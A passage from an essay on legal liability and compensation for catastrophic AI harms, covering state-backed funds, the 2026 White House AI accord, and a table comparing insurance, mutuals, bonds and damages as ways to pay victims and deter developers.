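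If governments finance the fund, owners may keep the profits while the public takes the losses, which is one reason to share Tran's doubts about using public money for AI. Another is that public coverage could weaken companies' incentive to invest in safety. If governments promised to cover losses above $50 billion for the company in the pandemic example, its own expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $500 million, while its expected gain would stay at $100 billion.

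It would be better to avoid this by charging developers in advance for the guarantee, with a fee that rises with the danger, or by recovering the money from the industry afterwards, than by cruelly refusing to help victims. America's terrorism insurance programme recovers part of the money afterwards through a surcharge on policies, so customers bear some of the cost, as Keating recommends.

Lawsuits across borders would also need help from governments. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, enforce each other's liability judgments, but he doubts they will agree to one.

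### The White House accord

None of these schemes is in force for frontier AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contains no promise to compensate anyone, carry insurance or pay into a fund.

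The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. According to The Western Journal, the signatories said only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. A law based on those steps would still impose no duty to pay.

The audits could still affect lawsuits. If a company ignored an auditor's warning and the harm then occurred, the victims would have good evidence of recklessness, which courts now require for punitive damages. A clean audit would likewise give the company evidence that it had not been reckless.

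Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis from late October, similarly describes the FRONTIER Act, then before Congress, as a matter of risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. As of December 2026, no American law appears to require a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe or contribute to a fund for its victims. People who suffer harm can rely only on the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

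Crowell & Moring also report that plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A mutual whose members inspected each other's safety work might attract similar suits, so Congress would probably have to protect it explicitly.

### How far the money goes

| Instrument | Pays the people harmed? | Deters the developer? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
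| Ordinary damages | Yes, if they sue and win | Yes | Beyond the company's assets |
| Required insurance | Yes | Yes, through premiums and refusals | Beyond about $10 billion today |
| Near-miss damages | Only those hurt in the near-miss | Yes | If no near-miss comes first, or the award exceeds the company's assets |
| Pool with equal shares and a cap | Yes | Weakly | Beyond the cap |
| Industry mutual | Yes | Partly, if members inspect each other | When the members fail together |
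| Catastrophe bonds | Yes | Weakly, through the interest rate | Beyond the money in the trust |
| State-backed fund | Yes | Hardly, unless developers pay a fee that rises with risk | Beyond what taxpayers will bear |

Suppose an AI-run cyberattack does $100 billion of damage, and the developer has $10 billion of insurance and access to a $30 billion mutual. The developer would have to pay the remaining $60 billion itself. A company worth $1 trillion before the attack could probably do that, even if its shares fell by half, and the prospect of paying would give it a strong reason to prevent the attack. Victims could recover most of their losses, provided the law let them claim for lost business as well as physical damage.

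In the $50 trillion pandemic, victims could collect at most 2% of the loss from the company, and the same insurance and mutual would add less than 0.1%. A state-backed fund could pay more, but the pandemic would also affect the taxpayers who financed it, and the courts might have stopped working.

No claimant or court would survive human extinction, so the law can only act on that risk beforehand, when an insurer refuses to cover a model, a court stops a dangerous test, or a company pays heavily for an accident that could have been far worse. The attack on Hugging Face was such an accident, and OpenAI has not yet had to pay for the larger danger it revealed.
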